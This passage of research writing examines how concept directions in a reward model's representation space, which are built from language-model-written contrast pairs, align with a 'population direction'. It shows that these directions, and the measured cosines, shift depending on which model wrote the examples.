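To find out what the population direction rewards, Eldagla and colleagues measured its cosine with eleven concept directions. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that concept, then took the difference of means as the concept's direction. The cosines were small. The three largest were 0.077 for confidence, 0.065 for helpfulness and 0.062 for fluency, but seven of the eleven were larger than random directions would usually produce.

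They then had a second language model write examples for six concepts from the same prompts. The table compares the resulting directions. The last column shows the similarity between two directions from separate halves of one model's examples.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961, 0.981 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990, 0.981 |
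| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956, 0.986 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971, 0.942 |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972, 0.952 |
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850, 0.945 |
| Mean | 0.667 | about 0.95 |

Each model's examples gave a consistent direction, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences. The two repetition directions are even partly opposed, although both sets of examples looked correct when the researchers checked them. The sign of the population direction's cosine with a repetition direction could therefore easily depend on which model's examples are used, so the value of −0.041 measured with one of them is only weak evidence that the population direction slightly penalises repetition.

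Small alignments are especially sensitive to which model wrote the examples. The two confidence directions have a cosine of 0.758, so a vector with a cosine of 0.077 with one could have any cosine from −0.59 to 0.71 with the other, though actual changes will usually be much smaller. When Eldagla and colleagues used the second model's examples, the concepts stayed in the same order, but diversity could no longer be distinguished from random directions. They recommend always reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models.

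The names also make the concepts seem more distinct than they are. Eldagla and colleagues estimate that the eleven directions amount to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the directions for safety and values have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Larger cosines vary with the examples too. Nadaf measured concept directions against the reward head of a Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and Eldagla and colleagues did the same with different texts. They got nearly the same cosine for confidence, 0.261 and 0.252, but for helpfulness Nadaf got 0.290 and Eldagla and colleagues got 0.494.
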